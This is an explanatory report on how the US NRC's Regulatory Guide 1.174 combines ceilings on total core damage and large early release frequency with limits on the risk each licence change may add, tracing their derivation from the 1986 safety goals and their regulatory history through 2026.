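# Combined absolute and incremental risk acceptance guidelines in US nuclear licensing

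## Licence changes, core damage and the two questions about risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, uses combined absolute and incremental risk acceptance guidelines when a plant's owner asks to change its licence and supports the request with a risk calculation. These numerical tests cover both the plant's total risk (the absolute criterion) and the risk that the change would add (the incremental criterion). The NRC put both criteria on one chart in Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998. The current version is Revision 3, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It applies to light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water.

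### The licensing basis and how owners change it

A plant's licensing basis is the set of requirements, commitments and documented design on which its licence depends. It includes the regulations, the licence conditions, the owner's commitments to the NRC, and the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it should withstand. It also includes the technical specifications, which set operating limits such as how long a safety pump may be out of service before the operators must shut down the reactor.

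An owner may think that some requirements are stricter than safety needs. For example, technicians may have to test a valve every three months even though it has never failed a test, or finish a five-day repair in three days. Relaxing the requirement would save money and staff time, and might spare workers some radiation exposure. The NRC will count all of these as benefits, but expects them to be in proportion to any added risk. In the original guide, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), the staff wrote that owners who look for excessive requirements should also identify parts of the plant that need strengthening.

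Under the Atomic Energy Act, an owner must seek a licence amendment for any significant change to the plant or its procedures. The Commission has wide discretion to decide which changes are significant, as it noted in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of rule changes that the NRC proposed in July 2026. The owner files an application that fully describes the change, and the NRC's staff reviews it. Owners don't need prior approval for changes that are not significant.

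Not every application needs a risk calculation. If a request stays within positions the staff has already approved, the staff normally judges it by traditional, or deterministic, engineering analysis, in which an engineer checks, on pessimistic assumptions, that the plant can cope with each of a fixed set of accidents. If a request goes beyond those positions, the owner may volunteer risk figures or the staff may ask for them. If the owner declines to provide them, the staff decides on the traditional evidence alone and may reject the request.

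### From one accident to a yearly frequency

The risk figures come from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences and estimates how often each would occur. The following example illustrates the method for one sequence, using invented figures.

A storm cuts the plant off from the electricity grid. This is the initiating event, and suppose that it happens about 0.03 times a year, or once in 33 years. The reactor shuts down at once, but its fuel goes on giving off heat, and the cooling pumps need power. Two diesel generators should supply it. If each fails one time in 50, and the failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail one time in 2,500. In practice they may share a batch of bad fuel or a mistake by the same maintenance crew, so the analyst raises the joint figure to one in 1,000. Finally, suppose that in one case in ten nobody restores power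 before the fuel overheats. The outcome is core damage, and its frequency is the product of the steps:

0.03 per year × 0.001 × 0.1 = 3 × 10^-6 per year.

Analysts repeat this for many sequences. Some begin with a broken pipe or a failed component, others with a fire, a flood, high winds or an earthquake. A full-scope PRA covers the reactor at low power and during shutdown as well as at full power. Analysts then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year.

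A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. A CDF of 10^-4 per reactor-year means one expected accident in 10,000 years of running a single reactor, or one in a century across a fleet of 100. Nobody can check so low a frequency by watching one plant. It is calculated from a model, and anything the model leaves out is missing from the result.

Core damage may not hurt anyone outside the plant, because a sealed containment building surrounds the reactor. So the NRC uses a second measure, the large early release frequency (LERF), which adds up the frequencies of only those accidents in which radioactive material escapes rapidly and unfiltered before emergency measures such as evacuation can take effect. Typically, the containment breaks soon after the molten core gets through the reactor vessel, operators have failed to seal the containment, or the release bypasses it. If the containment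 in the storm example failed early one time in 20, the sequence would add 1.5 × 10^-7 per reactor-year to the plant's LERF.

The Commission is ultimately concerned with the chance that a neighbour of the plant dies. The NRC uses CDF as a proxy for the risk of a later death from cancer, and LERF as a proxy for the risk of an early death from radiation. An owner may in principle calculate those risks directly, but this takes a Level 3 PRA, which follows the release into the surrounding population and requires further assumptions. According to the NRC in 2026, current practice among US plants is to use a Level 1 PRA, which stops at core damage, with a limited Level 2 PRA, which goes as far as the release from containment.

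### The 1995 policy on risk calculations

The guide grew out of a policy statement on PRA that the Commission published in August 1995. The Commission wanted PRA used more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data could support it, and as a complement to deterministic analysis. The staff was to use PRA to remove unnecessary conservatism where practical and to support new requirements where appropriate. Estimates were to be as realistic as practicable, with the supporting data open to public review. Existing rules stayed binding until the NRC revised them. The main benefit the Commission expected was better safety decisions. It also expected more efficient use of the agency's resources and a lighter burden on owners.

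Turning this into a procedure took about three years. According to the NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the staff published drafts in June 1997, held a workshop that August and received roughly 40 sets of written comments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, called the drafts a milestone but worried about the numerical guidelines, the treatment of uncertainty, the quality that the NRC would demand of a PRA, and whether preparing an application would cost owners more than the relief was worth. The staff replied in 1998 that only experience would settle the question of cost.

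### Why the NRC asks both questions

Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses a PRA to estimate both the plant's baseline risk, meaning its total CDF and LERF before the change, and how much the change would alter those totals. The NRC writes the differences as ΔCDF and ΔLERF. Either estimate alone would be inadequate, as a simple case shows.

Two imaginary plants, A and B, have CDFs of 2 × 10^-5 and 3 × 10^-4 per reactor-year. The NRC's guideline for total CDF, which it derived from its safety goals, is 10^-4; this report calls it the ceiling. Both owners propose the same relaxation of a testing schedule, which would add 5 × 10^-6 to each plant's CDF.

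A regulator who looked only at the increase would have to treat the two requests alike, although Plant B is already at three times the ceiling. Percentages would be even more misleading, because the increase is 25 percent at Plant A and under 2 percent at Plant B, which makes the request for the more dangerous plant seem smaller.

If the regulator looked only at the total, Plant B's request would fail, which seems right. But Plant A's owner could request a much larger change, one that added 7 × 10^-5, and still pass, because the new total of 9 × 10^-5 is under the ceiling. That single change would raise the plant's risk to four and a half times its old level.

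When it applies both tests, the NRC would consider the small change at Plant A but would not normally consider the same change at Plant B, or the large change at any plant. The exact rules depend on which region of the chart a request falls in, and the NRC is more lenient with very small increases.

### Adequate protection and the margin above it

US law sets a minimum standard for nuclear plants called adequate protection. The NRC must reasonably assure this level of protection of public health and safety regardless of economic cost. The safety goals, which the Commission adopted as policy in 1986, go beyond that minimum. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risks people already face.

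The ceiling on the chart relates to the safety goals, so a calculated CDF above 10^-4 does not by itself mean that a plant lacks adequate protection or has broken a rule. However, the plant can then add no more than a very small amount of risk. If its total risk seems to be considerably above the ceiling, the NRC wants the focus to be on reducing it.

NRC staff acknowledged in 1998, and again in 2018, that a system could let owners drop any measure not needed for adequate protection if the measure cost more than its safety benefit justified or did little to reduce risk. The agency rejected this approach because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up in the design, construction and operation of plants, even in a mature industry. A plant operating exactly at the legal minimum would fall below it when another such problem was discovered. The NRC therefore wants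 reactors to run routinely at a "prudent margin" above adequate protection, and it offers the numerical objectives it drew from the safety goals as an example of such a margin.

This was a new use for the goals. The 1995 policy statement had given them a role in deciding whether to impose new generic requirements, which apply across many plants. The guide applies numbers derived from the goals to decisions about a single plant, including decisions to relax requirements as well as to add them.

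Meeting the numerical guidelines is not enough to get an amendment approved, because the chart covers only the fourth of five principles that the NRC expects a change to satisfy: (1) it complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption; (2) it is consistent with defence in depth (successive independent layers of protection); (3) it keeps sufficient safety margins; (4) any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals; and (5) the owner monitors its effects afterwards.

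### What kind of document the guide is

The NRC writes regulatory guides to describe methods that its staff will accept. An owner may use another method if it gives the NRC a basis for the findings that the law requires. In the notice announcing Revision 3 of its guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the NRC wrote that it had no current intention of imposing the guide on existing licence holders. The same notice classes the guide as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, but that classification concerns how agencies report to Congress and does not make the guide binding on owners.

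Although use of the guide is voluntary, the owner must show that its risk methods and data suit the decision. The NRC also says that owners who do not follow its companion guide on the acceptability of a PRA may face a wider review or a lower place in the review queue.

The NRC has issued the guide four times, in July 1998, November 2002, May 2011 and January 2018. The staff revised it in 2018 mainly to explain defence in depth more precisely, as the Commission had told them to do in 2011 and again in 2016. They also expanded the discussion of uncertainty and added material on new reactors. The main numbers stayed the same, with a CDF ceiling of 10^-4 and an upper limit of 10^-5 on an ordinary increase in both the 1998 and 2018 versions.

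Revision 3 appears to be still current in December 2026, though the rules around it are changing quickly. It was the latest version in the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, when the agency last reviewed that page in February 2026. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. The rule changes that the agency proposed in July 2026 are part of that work. They cite Revision 3 as the guide in use, and none of the 24 accompanying draft guidance documents would revise it.

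In slides for a public meeting in August, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), NRC staff estimated that the rule would be final in December 2026. The rule was evidently not yet final in late October, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order was a different rule, on reusing evidence from government reactor demonstrations. The NRC's separate *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), for staff who review risk assessments, would supplement the existing guidance.

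## Setting the ceiling on total risk

The ceilings of 10^-4 for CDF and 10^-5 for LERF are accident frequencies, but the policy behind them concerns deaths among people living near a plant. To connect the two, NRC staff needed a rule for how much extra risk is acceptable, US death rates, and an estimate of the chance that an accident would kill someone living nearby. The LERF ceiling follows fairly closely from the health policy. The CDF ceiling is much stricter than that policy requires, and the Commission had other reasons for it.

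### The 1986 safety goals

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After a presidential commission reported on the accident, the NRC promised an explicit policy on safety. It held workshops in 1981, began testing a version in 1983 and adopted the final policy in 1986.

The policy sets two qualitative goals. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The plant's risk to society should be no greater than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

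The Commission then added two quantitative health objectives to gauge whether plants meet the goals. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people in the area, the risk of cancer death from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

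The 0.1 percent figure is a judgement. The Commission considered it low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about the risk, but added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) proposed a revision that kept this reasoning and most of the other 1986 text. William Travers was then executive director for operations, the head of the NRC's staff.

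The calculated risk also depends on who is counted as living near the plant. For prompt death, the Commission chose people within one mile of the site boundary, and if nobody lives there, the analyst assumes that someone does. For cancer, it chose people within ten miles. The 1983 version had used 50 miles, which would have lowered the average by including people who live farther away and face less risk. Both objectives exclude sabotage, the theft of nuclear material and the rest of the fuel cycle.

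### From death rates to health objectives

The NRC has traditionally assumed that accidents kill one American in 2,000 each year and that cancer kills one in 500. Taking 0.1 percent of each rate gives the health objectives:

Prompt death: 5 × 10^-4 × 0.001 = 5 × 10^-7 per year, or one in two million.

Cancer death: 2 × 10^-3 × 0.001 = 2 × 10^-6 per year, or one in 500,000.

These death rates are old. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), a paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, traces the accident figure to data from the 1970s, when motor vehicles caused about half of the deaths. By 2022 the accident rate had risen to 6.8 × 10^-4, largely because of drug overdoses, and the cancer rate had fallen to 1.4 × 10^-3. Because the objective is defined as a share of other risks, a rise in overdose deaths would permit a slightly more dangerous reactor. White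 doubts that overdoses belong in the total, since the policy refers to accidents to which the public is "generally exposed".

Cancer death rates also vary widely between states. In 2022 the rate was 1.78 × 10^-3 in Mississippi and 1.16 × 10^-3 in Utah. An objective based on the national average would therefore allow a plant in Utah to add more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' cancer risk.

### From health objectives to accident frequencies

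A neighbour's yearly risk of death from one kind of accident is the accident's yearly frequency multiplied by the chance that it kills that person. Dividing the health objective by that chance gives the highest frequency that still meets the objective. NRC staff did this in an appendix to the *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure for Future Plant Licensing* (2007), and White repeats their calculation. The chances of death come from a Level 3 PRA of one plant, Surry in Virginia.

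For LERF, the staff assumed that all the risk of early death comes from one severe accident sequence, in which the containment fails early and on a large scale, before people can leave. A person nearby then has about a 3 percent chance of an early death. For CDF, they assumed that every core damage accident leads to a large release, but late enough for evacuation to work. In that case nobody dies early, and the chance of a later cancer death is about 0.4 percent.

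| Step | Early death and LERF | Cancer death and CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly US death rate | 5 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-3 |
| Health objective (0.1 percent of that rate) | 5 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Chance that the accident kills a given neighbour | 3 × 10^-2 | 4 × 10^-3 |
| Objective divided by that chance | 1.67 × 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| Ceiling | 10^-5 | 10^-4 |
| Share of the objective used up at the ceiling | 60 percent | 20 percent |

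The staff rounded both results down to a power of ten. This lowers the LERF ceiling modestly but cuts the CDF ceiling to a fifth of the calculated value. Rounding also makes the ceilings insensitive to the death rates. With the 2022 figures, the same divisions give about 2.3 × 10^-5 for LERF and 3.5 × 10^-4 for CDF, which would round down to the same ceilings.

Even the LERF figure is more conservative than it appears. In the Surry study, the release behind the 3 percent figure contributed only 8 percent of the plant's total risk of early death. White lists seven releases separately, and their frequency-weighted average chance of killing a given neighbour is about 1.1 percent. Using that average would give a LERF of about 4 × 10^-5. For cancer, the release the staff chose contributed about 0.2 percent of Surry's risk. These results are for one plant, however, and accidents at another plant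 could be more or less deadly to its neighbours.

The gap between the CDF ceiling and the cancer objective grows when the analysis accounts for containment. Suppose the containment prevents a large release in nine out of ten core damage accidents. A plant at the CDF ceiling would then pose only 2 percent of the risk allowed by the cancer objective, and the objective alone would permit a CDF of 5 × 10^-3. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core damage accident every two years on average.

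### Why the core damage ceiling stayed at 10^-4

The Surry calculation is more a check on the CDF ceiling than its origin, because the Commission had endorsed 10^-4 by 1990. The staff had proposed that figure the year before in SECY-89-102 (SECY is the label for staff papers to the Commission). In its reply of 15 June 1990, the Commission called a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging the regulations that aim to prevent accidents. It wanted separate objectives for preventing accidents and for limiting their consequences, so that a plant would keep a balance among its barriers.

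The 1986 policy had already given reasons to prevent core damage even if nobody outside the plant is hurt: such an accident can lead to a worse one, erode public confidence in nuclear power, and make the industry's future less predictable.

In August 1996 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the Commission, observed that the health objectives alone could allow a CDF above 10^-3. It recommended keeping the CDF value of 10^-4 and promoting it to a fundamental safety goal, equal in rank to the health objectives.

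Shirley Ann Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, asked the staff in July 1997 to weigh this proposal. In its favour, she noted that the agency already treated 10^-4 as a fundamental goal in practice, and that adopting it would express the defence-in-depth philosophy. Against it, several operating plants did not meet 10^-4 according to their own risk studies. The health objectives were also based on comparison with society's other risks, and 10^-4 was hard to justify that way.

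According to the staff's analysis in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998), a CDF goal would be easier for the public to understand than a health goal. It would also be less uncertain, because analysts would not have to predict what happens after the core melts. But some plants that met the health objectives would fail it, and a CDF goal without a matching goal for releases might suggest that the containment hardly matters. The guide avoids the second problem by setting ceilings on both core damage and large early releases. At a plant exactly at both ceilings, one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release.

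Industry representatives objected at a public workshop in November 1999 that the promotion would in effect create a new and much more conservative safety goal. The calculations above support this objection. The representative of the consumer group Public Citizen had the opposite concern, fearing that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its regulations, and also doubted that existing PRAs were valid.

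Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, largely accepted the industry's point, acknowledging that a fundamental goal of 10^-4 could be more restrictive than the health objectives at most plants and could become a new safety expectation. He therefore recommended keeping 10^-4 as a subsidiary objective, a practical target for preventing core damage. He also proposed a new qualitative goal that no severe core damage accident should occur at a US plant. The Commission rejected the new goal in June 2000 and told the staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

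The industry got its way on the number's status, but the number stayed on the chart. Callan had pointed out in 1998 that raising its status would make little practical difference, because the staff already used it as a benchmark for both generic and plant-specific decisions.

### Why the ceiling does not measure deaths directly

*Draft Regulatory Guides, Standard Review Plans and NUREG Document* (Callan, 1997) gives three reasons for the NRC to use CDF and LERF instead of asking every owner to calculate the risk of death and compare it with the health objectives. Owners would need only a simpler PRA, they would avoid the large uncertainties of a Level 3 analysis, and the approach followed an earlier Commission instruction to keep site selection separate from plant design. In 2000 Travers added that LERF depends on activities that the owner controls.

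The drawback of a single LERF ceiling is that it has to serve every site. In 1996 the advisory committee considered whether the LERF goal should vary by site, but left the question open. In April 1997 it called for LERF calculations at each site to check that the staff's proposed figure was suitable. Committee member Thomas Kress wanted the staff to derive the ceilings directly from the early-death objective and make them strict enough to cover all existing sites.

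Sites with several reactors pose another difficulty. The NRC has traditionally calculated risk for each reactor separately, as its *Feasibility Study* acknowledged in 2007. Under the staff's assumptions, a reactor at the LERF ceiling poses 60 percent of the risk allowed by the early-death objective, so two on the same site would exceed it. The study proposed adding up the risk from all future reactors on a site, but not from existing ones. The study was research and did not represent the staff's position.

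Neither ceiling directly accounts for contaminated land, because the health objectives count only deaths. The staff raised this gap in 1998, citing the 1986 Chernobyl accident as an example and noting that the Commission had approved the safety goals a few months after it without a goal for land. In 2000 the staff recommended against a numerical goal, partly because the available models were weak at predicting contamination far from a plant. The NRC does count contaminated land when it weighs the costs and benefits of new requirements.

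### The abandoned large-release guideline

In its 1986 policy, the Commission also asked the staff to examine a much lower guideline, under which a large release of radioactive material, early or late, would happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

The staff tried to define a "large release" that would fit this frequency, but gave up in 1993 after finding that any such guideline would be significantly stricter than the health objectives. For example, using the Surry figures, if a release gives a neighbour a 3 percent chance of early death and happens once in a million years, the yearly risk is 3 × 10^-8, only 6 percent of the objective. The Commission agreed to end the work in June 1993.

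The LERF ceiling of 10^-5 became the new surrogate for the early-death objective. Callan wrote in 1997 that the staff would still respect the intent of the older guideline by giving more management attention to requests from plants with a LERF between 10^-6 and 10^-5. White still lists a large release frequency below 10^-6 among the NRC's surrogate objectives, though he notes that the agency and applicants now generally use LERF.

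### Generic goals applied to single plants

In the June 1990 memorandum, the Commission told the staff to use the safety goals "in a more generic sense and not to make specific licensing decisions". The goals were meant to define how safe is safe enough, and therefore how far the staff should go in proposing improvements across many plants.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 departed from that instruction, as Callan told the Commission when he sent the draft in 1997. The Commission had tentatively approved plant-specific use that January, subject to a legal analysis.

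The advisory committee supported the change. In April 1997 it argued that there seemed to be no alternative, because the NRC licenses plants individually and needs some top-level standard of acceptable risk. It also thought that the risk at some licensed plants was probably above the safety goals and at others below. The committee thought the NRC could let the owner of a plant below the goals use part of the margin. Risk above the goals would have to be reduced eventually, within the rules that restrict new requirements on existing plants.

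This argument is reasonable, but using the benchmark this way requires more precision. A benchmark for improving regulations can be rough, because an error of a factor of two in one plant's PRA hardly affects a decision about the whole fleet. When regulators use the same benchmark to decide whether a particular owner may relax a test, that error can put the plant on the wrong side of it. The guide therefore calls for comparing mean estimates with the ceiling, and for more analysis when a plant is close to it.

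### A newer way to state total risk

CDF and LERF suit large light-water reactors, and the calculations behind them assume a thermal output of 2,441 megawatts. White points out that a 5-megawatt microreactor would contain several orders of magnitude less radioactive material, so damage to its core could do far less harm. Some new designs rely on coated fuel particles instead of a conventional containment to hold in radioactive material.

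In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that could cover any reactor technology, which became Part 53 of the agency's regulations. Early drafts would have required applicants to show that their plants met the health objectives, which until then had been policy, not law. One critic, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, argued in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* (2022) that the objectives were not a viable metric.

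The staff kept the requirement in the draft they sent to the Commission in March 2023, but all four commissioners rejected it. Annie Caputo wanted the objectives to remain a gauge of safety outside the rule. Christopher Hanson, then the chair, thought that making them the only measure of cumulative risk would be needlessly inflexible. In March 2024 the Commission told the staff to instead require a "comprehensive plant risk metric", which would approximate the facility's total risk and be one of several requirements.

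The NRC affirmed the final Part 53 rule on 25 March 2026. Part 53 is a voluntary route to a licence, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates. Applicants who choose it must propose comprehensive risk metrics and a performance objective for each. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the requirement covers events other than design-basis accidents, the fixed set of accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle.

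An absolute criterion has moved from guidance into regulation, but without a fixed number. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the owner compares the plant with a ceiling set by the NRC, whereas under Part 53 the applicant proposes both the measure and the target, and the NRC decides whether they are acceptable. An applicant could propose core damage frequency and large early release frequency, the health objectives, or a new measure. White complained in 2024 that the proposed rule gave little indication of what the NRC would accept.

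In August 2026 the NRC published a notice of DG-1443, its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) on comprehensive risk metrics. The guide describes acceptable ways to develop the metrics and their objectives, and would become Regulatory Guide 1.263. The comment period closed on 21 September 2026, and the guide appears to have still been a draft in December.

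## Setting the limits on each increase

The ceiling applies to a plant's total risk, and separate limits apply to how much one licence change may add. For CDF, NRC staff chose limits of 10^-6 and 10^-5 per reactor-year. An increase below the lower limit counts as very small, and staff would not normally consider one above the upper limit. The LERF limits are ten times lower. Before choosing these limits, the NRC had to decide whether a risk calculation could justify any increase at all. It revisited them in 2010 because some new reactor designs had such low calculated risk that a permitted increase could multiply it a hundredfold.

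### Whether to allow any increase

In May 1996 the Commission asked its staff whether an owner's proposal should have to leave risk unchanged or could increase it. The staff replied in SECY-96-218 that October and explained their answer to the commissioners a few days later, at a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Briefing on PRA Implementation Plan* (1996). Gary Holahan, who directed the NRC's systems safety and analysis division, said the NRC could either hold each plant's risk at its current level or allow small increases under certain circumstances and write guidance on what "small" meant.

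Holahan recommended allowing small increases. He pointed out that the staff already allowed them when they approved ordinary licence amendments, but without calculating their size. Under the new policy they would do it "consciously, knowingly, and with some numerical analysis". This is a good argument against a ban, because if the NRC prohibited only calculated increases, it could refuse a request from an owner who did the calculation but approve one from another owner who relied on traditional engineering evidence alone. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in principle, although the staff had not yet shown it an example of how they would set the limits.

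The staff had also considered judging each request by its effect on the whole country's nuclear risk, which would have preserved the generic character of the safety goals. Holahan said they found this untenable because they would need to understand every plant's risk assessments before deciding about any one plant, and they would be averaging a local increase over the entire nation. Almost any single request would have looked negligible because, as chairman Shirley Ann Jackson observed, an industry average is much harder to raise than one plant's figure.

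The Commission approved small increases on 22 January 1997. Its reply, *Staff Requirements* (NRC, 1997), told the staff to define "small" and "under certain conditions" more precisely, give a sound rationale and account explicitly for uncertainty. It also asked for a legal analysis of what would happen if an owner updated its PRA and a change the NRC had already approved became unacceptable under the new results.

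### The stricter draft of 1997

The NRC staff proposed their definitions in *Draft Regulatory Guides, Standard Review Plans and NUREG Document* (April 1997). They wanted risk to rise only in small steps, so there would be time to monitor the effects of each change and correct any problems before the next. They also thought it prudent to keep increases small until the agency had more experience with the method.

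Under the draft guide, which the NRC published for comment that June, if a plant's CDF or LERF was at or above its ceiling, the staff expected any proposal to reduce risk or leave it unchanged. Owners of plants below both ceilings could propose a CDF increase of up to 10^-5. An increase of more than 10^-6 would get a closer technical and management review, which would consider the quality of the analysis, the plant's baseline risk, the effect of earlier changes and the burden on operators. The review would also cover the plant's location, inspection findings and operating record.

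The draft was slightly stricter about large releases. A plant with a LERF between 10^-6 and 10^-5 was below the ceiling, but any increase in its LERF would get the closer review. A plant could avoid that review only if its LERF was below 10^-6 and the increase was less than 10^-7.

Even under the draft, an owner whose proposal exceeded a guideline could argue that the calculation omitted benefits of the change, that the analysis was pessimistic, or that other measures would offset the added risk. But a plant above the ceiling was normally expected not to increase its risk.

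The staff asked the public whether it was right to allow increases, whether the proposed limits were too strict or too liberal, and whether the guide should limit the number of increases an owner could propose in a year.

### The case for very small increases at any plant

By December 1997 the staff had changed their minds about plants above the ceiling. They had heard objections from industry and had worked with several owners on pilot applications. In the NRC's *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation* (SECY-97-287, 1997), they recommended that owners be allowed to propose very small increases whatever the plant's baseline.

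Their main concern was that, under the draft, owners and NRC reviewers could waste considerable time on changes in CDF and LERF too small to estimate meaningfully. Risk calculations were supposed to direct attention to the most important safety problems, and this work would draw attention away from them.

The staff also thought that a strict rule against increases was impractical, because nobody could rule out that an apparently neutral change increased risk by an extremely small amount. For example, an owner may want to test a valve less often. Fewer tests mean less wear and fewer mistakes by technicians, but a hidden fault may go unnoticed for longer. If the two effects are about equal, the analyst may be unable to tell whether risk has gone up or down. A strict rule would then reward owners for choosing assumptions that show no increase.

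Industry commenters objected that many plants would exceed the CDF ceiling once their owners counted every kind of initiating event, which would leave those owners able to propose few changes. They added that the ceiling was much stricter than the health objectives. The number of plants above the ceiling is a weaker argument for relaxing the rule, because it could mean either that the ceiling is badly chosen or that many plants need improvement. The staff kept the ceiling, which they considered consistent with Commission policy, and relaxed only the rule for very small increases.

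The industry also argued, more persuasively, that the draft discouraged owners from doing fuller risk studies. Suppose an owner has calculated a CDF of 7 × 10^-5 from equipment failures at full power. Adding fires, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown raises the figure to 1.2 × 10^-4. The plant is no more dangerous, but under the draft its owner could no longer propose any increase. Permitting very small increases at any baseline reduces this disincentive but does not remove it, because the owner in this example would still lose the chance to propose an increase between 10^-6 and 10^-5.

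The staff acknowledged the main drawback, which is that plants above the ceiling could move further above it, though only in very small increments. A plant exactly at the ceiling would need 100 increases of 10^-6 each to double its CDF. But a plant above the ceiling is supposed to be getting safer, and this rule would let the NRC approve changes that make it slightly more dangerous.

The staff offered two safeguards. If a plant appeared to be above the ceiling, they would ask its owner to explain in writing why it could not practically make the change in a way that reduced risk, perhaps by combining it with others. They would also monitor the cumulative effect of approved changes.

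An explanation is requested only if someone notices that the plant's risk may be above the ceiling. For a very small increase, the owner would not need to assess the baseline in detail, so there might be little evidence of whether it is. In practice, the new rule largely removed the absolute criterion for the smallest requests, which went further than raising the allowance for high-risk plants.

### Why 10^-6 and 10^-7

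The NRC staff defined a very small increase as less than 10^-6 per reactor-year for CDF or less than 10^-7 for LERF. The June draft had already used these figures for plants below the ceiling. In December the staff gave several reasons for the figures but did not derive them from any single calculation.

Each figure is 1 percent of the matching ceiling. This makes the CDF and LERF limits consistent with each other, but it does not explain why the share should be 1 percent rather than 0.5 or 5 percent.

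The margin between the ceilings and the health objectives is a better reason. The staff did not show the arithmetic, but the Surry figures used earlier allow an estimate. If a core damage accident gives a neighbour a 0.4 percent chance of dying from cancer, raising the core damage frequency by 10^-6 per year adds 4 × 10^-9 to that person's yearly risk, or 0.2 percent of what the cancer objective allows. If a large early release gives a neighbour a 3 percent chance of early death, raising the frequency of such releases by 10^-7 per year adds 0.6 percent of the risk that the early-death objective allows.

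Not every plant has this margin. On the same assumptions, a plant with a LERF above 1.67 × 10^-5 already exceeds the early-death objective, and even a very small increase would take it further over. The rule still allows owners to propose such an increase. The health argument therefore supports the limit well for plants below the ceiling and, for CDF, even for plants somewhat above it, but it cannot justify a LERF increase at a plant that already fails the objective.

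The staff also cited typical calculated values of CDF and LERF, and typical frequencies of important accident sequences. In the invented storm example, a single sequence had a frequency of 3 × 10^-6 per year, so an increase of 10^-6 per year would equal a third of that sequence's frequency. That is small compared with the total frequency of all a plant's sequences, but an engineer would probably want to know about it.

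Another reason was consistency with the NRC's Regulatory Analysis Guidelines, which the staff use when they consider requiring improvements at existing plants. According to the NRC's June draft, these guidelines define how much CDF and containment performance would have to change before the staff considered requiring an improvement. If an improvement is too small for the NRC to require, an increase in risk of the same size may be too small to refuse. But when the NRC declines to require an improvement, the plant stays as it was, whereas approving an increase makes the plant slightly less safe, and the owner can then request another.

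The last reason was that the NRC staff considered 10^-6 for CDF and 10^-7 for LERF to be roughly the smallest changes that a PRA could resolve. They gave two examples of minor modelling choices that could easily shift the results by more than that. One is the truncation limit, the frequency below which the software discards a sequence to save computing time. The other is a recovery factor, the credit an analyst gives for the chance that operators repair or work around a failure.

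This is a strong reason not to argue over differences below 10^-6, but a weaker reason to believe they are harmless. If modelling choices can shift a result by more than 10^-6, the true increase from a change calculated to add 8 × 10^-7 may be two or three times as large. However, ΔCDF comes from running nearly the same model twice, so errors in parts of the model that the change does not affect should mostly cancel.

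A fixed limit of resolution of 10^-6 is plausible for a plant with a CDF of 5 × 10^-5, because it is 2 percent of the total. It makes little sense for a design with a total calculated CDF of 10^-7, since an increase of 10^-6 would be ten times that total.

The staff gave less explanation for the upper limits of 10^-5 for CDF and 10^-6 for LERF. In April they had said that these limits would keep the increases small and were consistent with the Regulatory Analysis Guidelines. Each limit is a tenth of the corresponding ceiling. On the Surry figures, a CDF increase of 10^-5 would use 2 percent of the cancer objective, and a LERF increase of 10^-6 would use 6 percent of the early-death objective. An owner could make several such changes before the health objectives became a constraint, but increases of this size are no longer trivial.

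### The Commission's approval and the three regions

The Commission approved the recommendation on 19 March 1998, on condition that owners track the cumulative effect of their changes and NRC staff monitor it. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1998), the Commission accepted both definitions of "very small" but told the staff to treat the values as "a guideline and not a hard cut-off". It also reminded them that risk calculations should not be used only to decide when to allow increases in risk. If a calculation revealed a significant weakness, the owner and the Commission might need to aim to reduce the risk.

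The decision completed the three regions of the chart in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The NRC will consider very small increases (Region III) whatever the plant's total risk, but small increases (Region II) only below the ceiling. It would not normally consider increases in Region I. For CDF, the main change from the draft is in how the NRC treats very small increases at plants above the ceiling, as the table shows. For LERF, the staff also dropped the closer review of very small increases at plants with a total LERF between 10^-6 and 10^-5.

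| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Plant below the ceiling, draft and final | Plant above the ceiling, 1997 draft | Plant above the ceiling, 1998 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a reduction | Considered | Considered | Considered |
| Less than 10^-6 | Considered | Not normally considered | Considered (Region III) |
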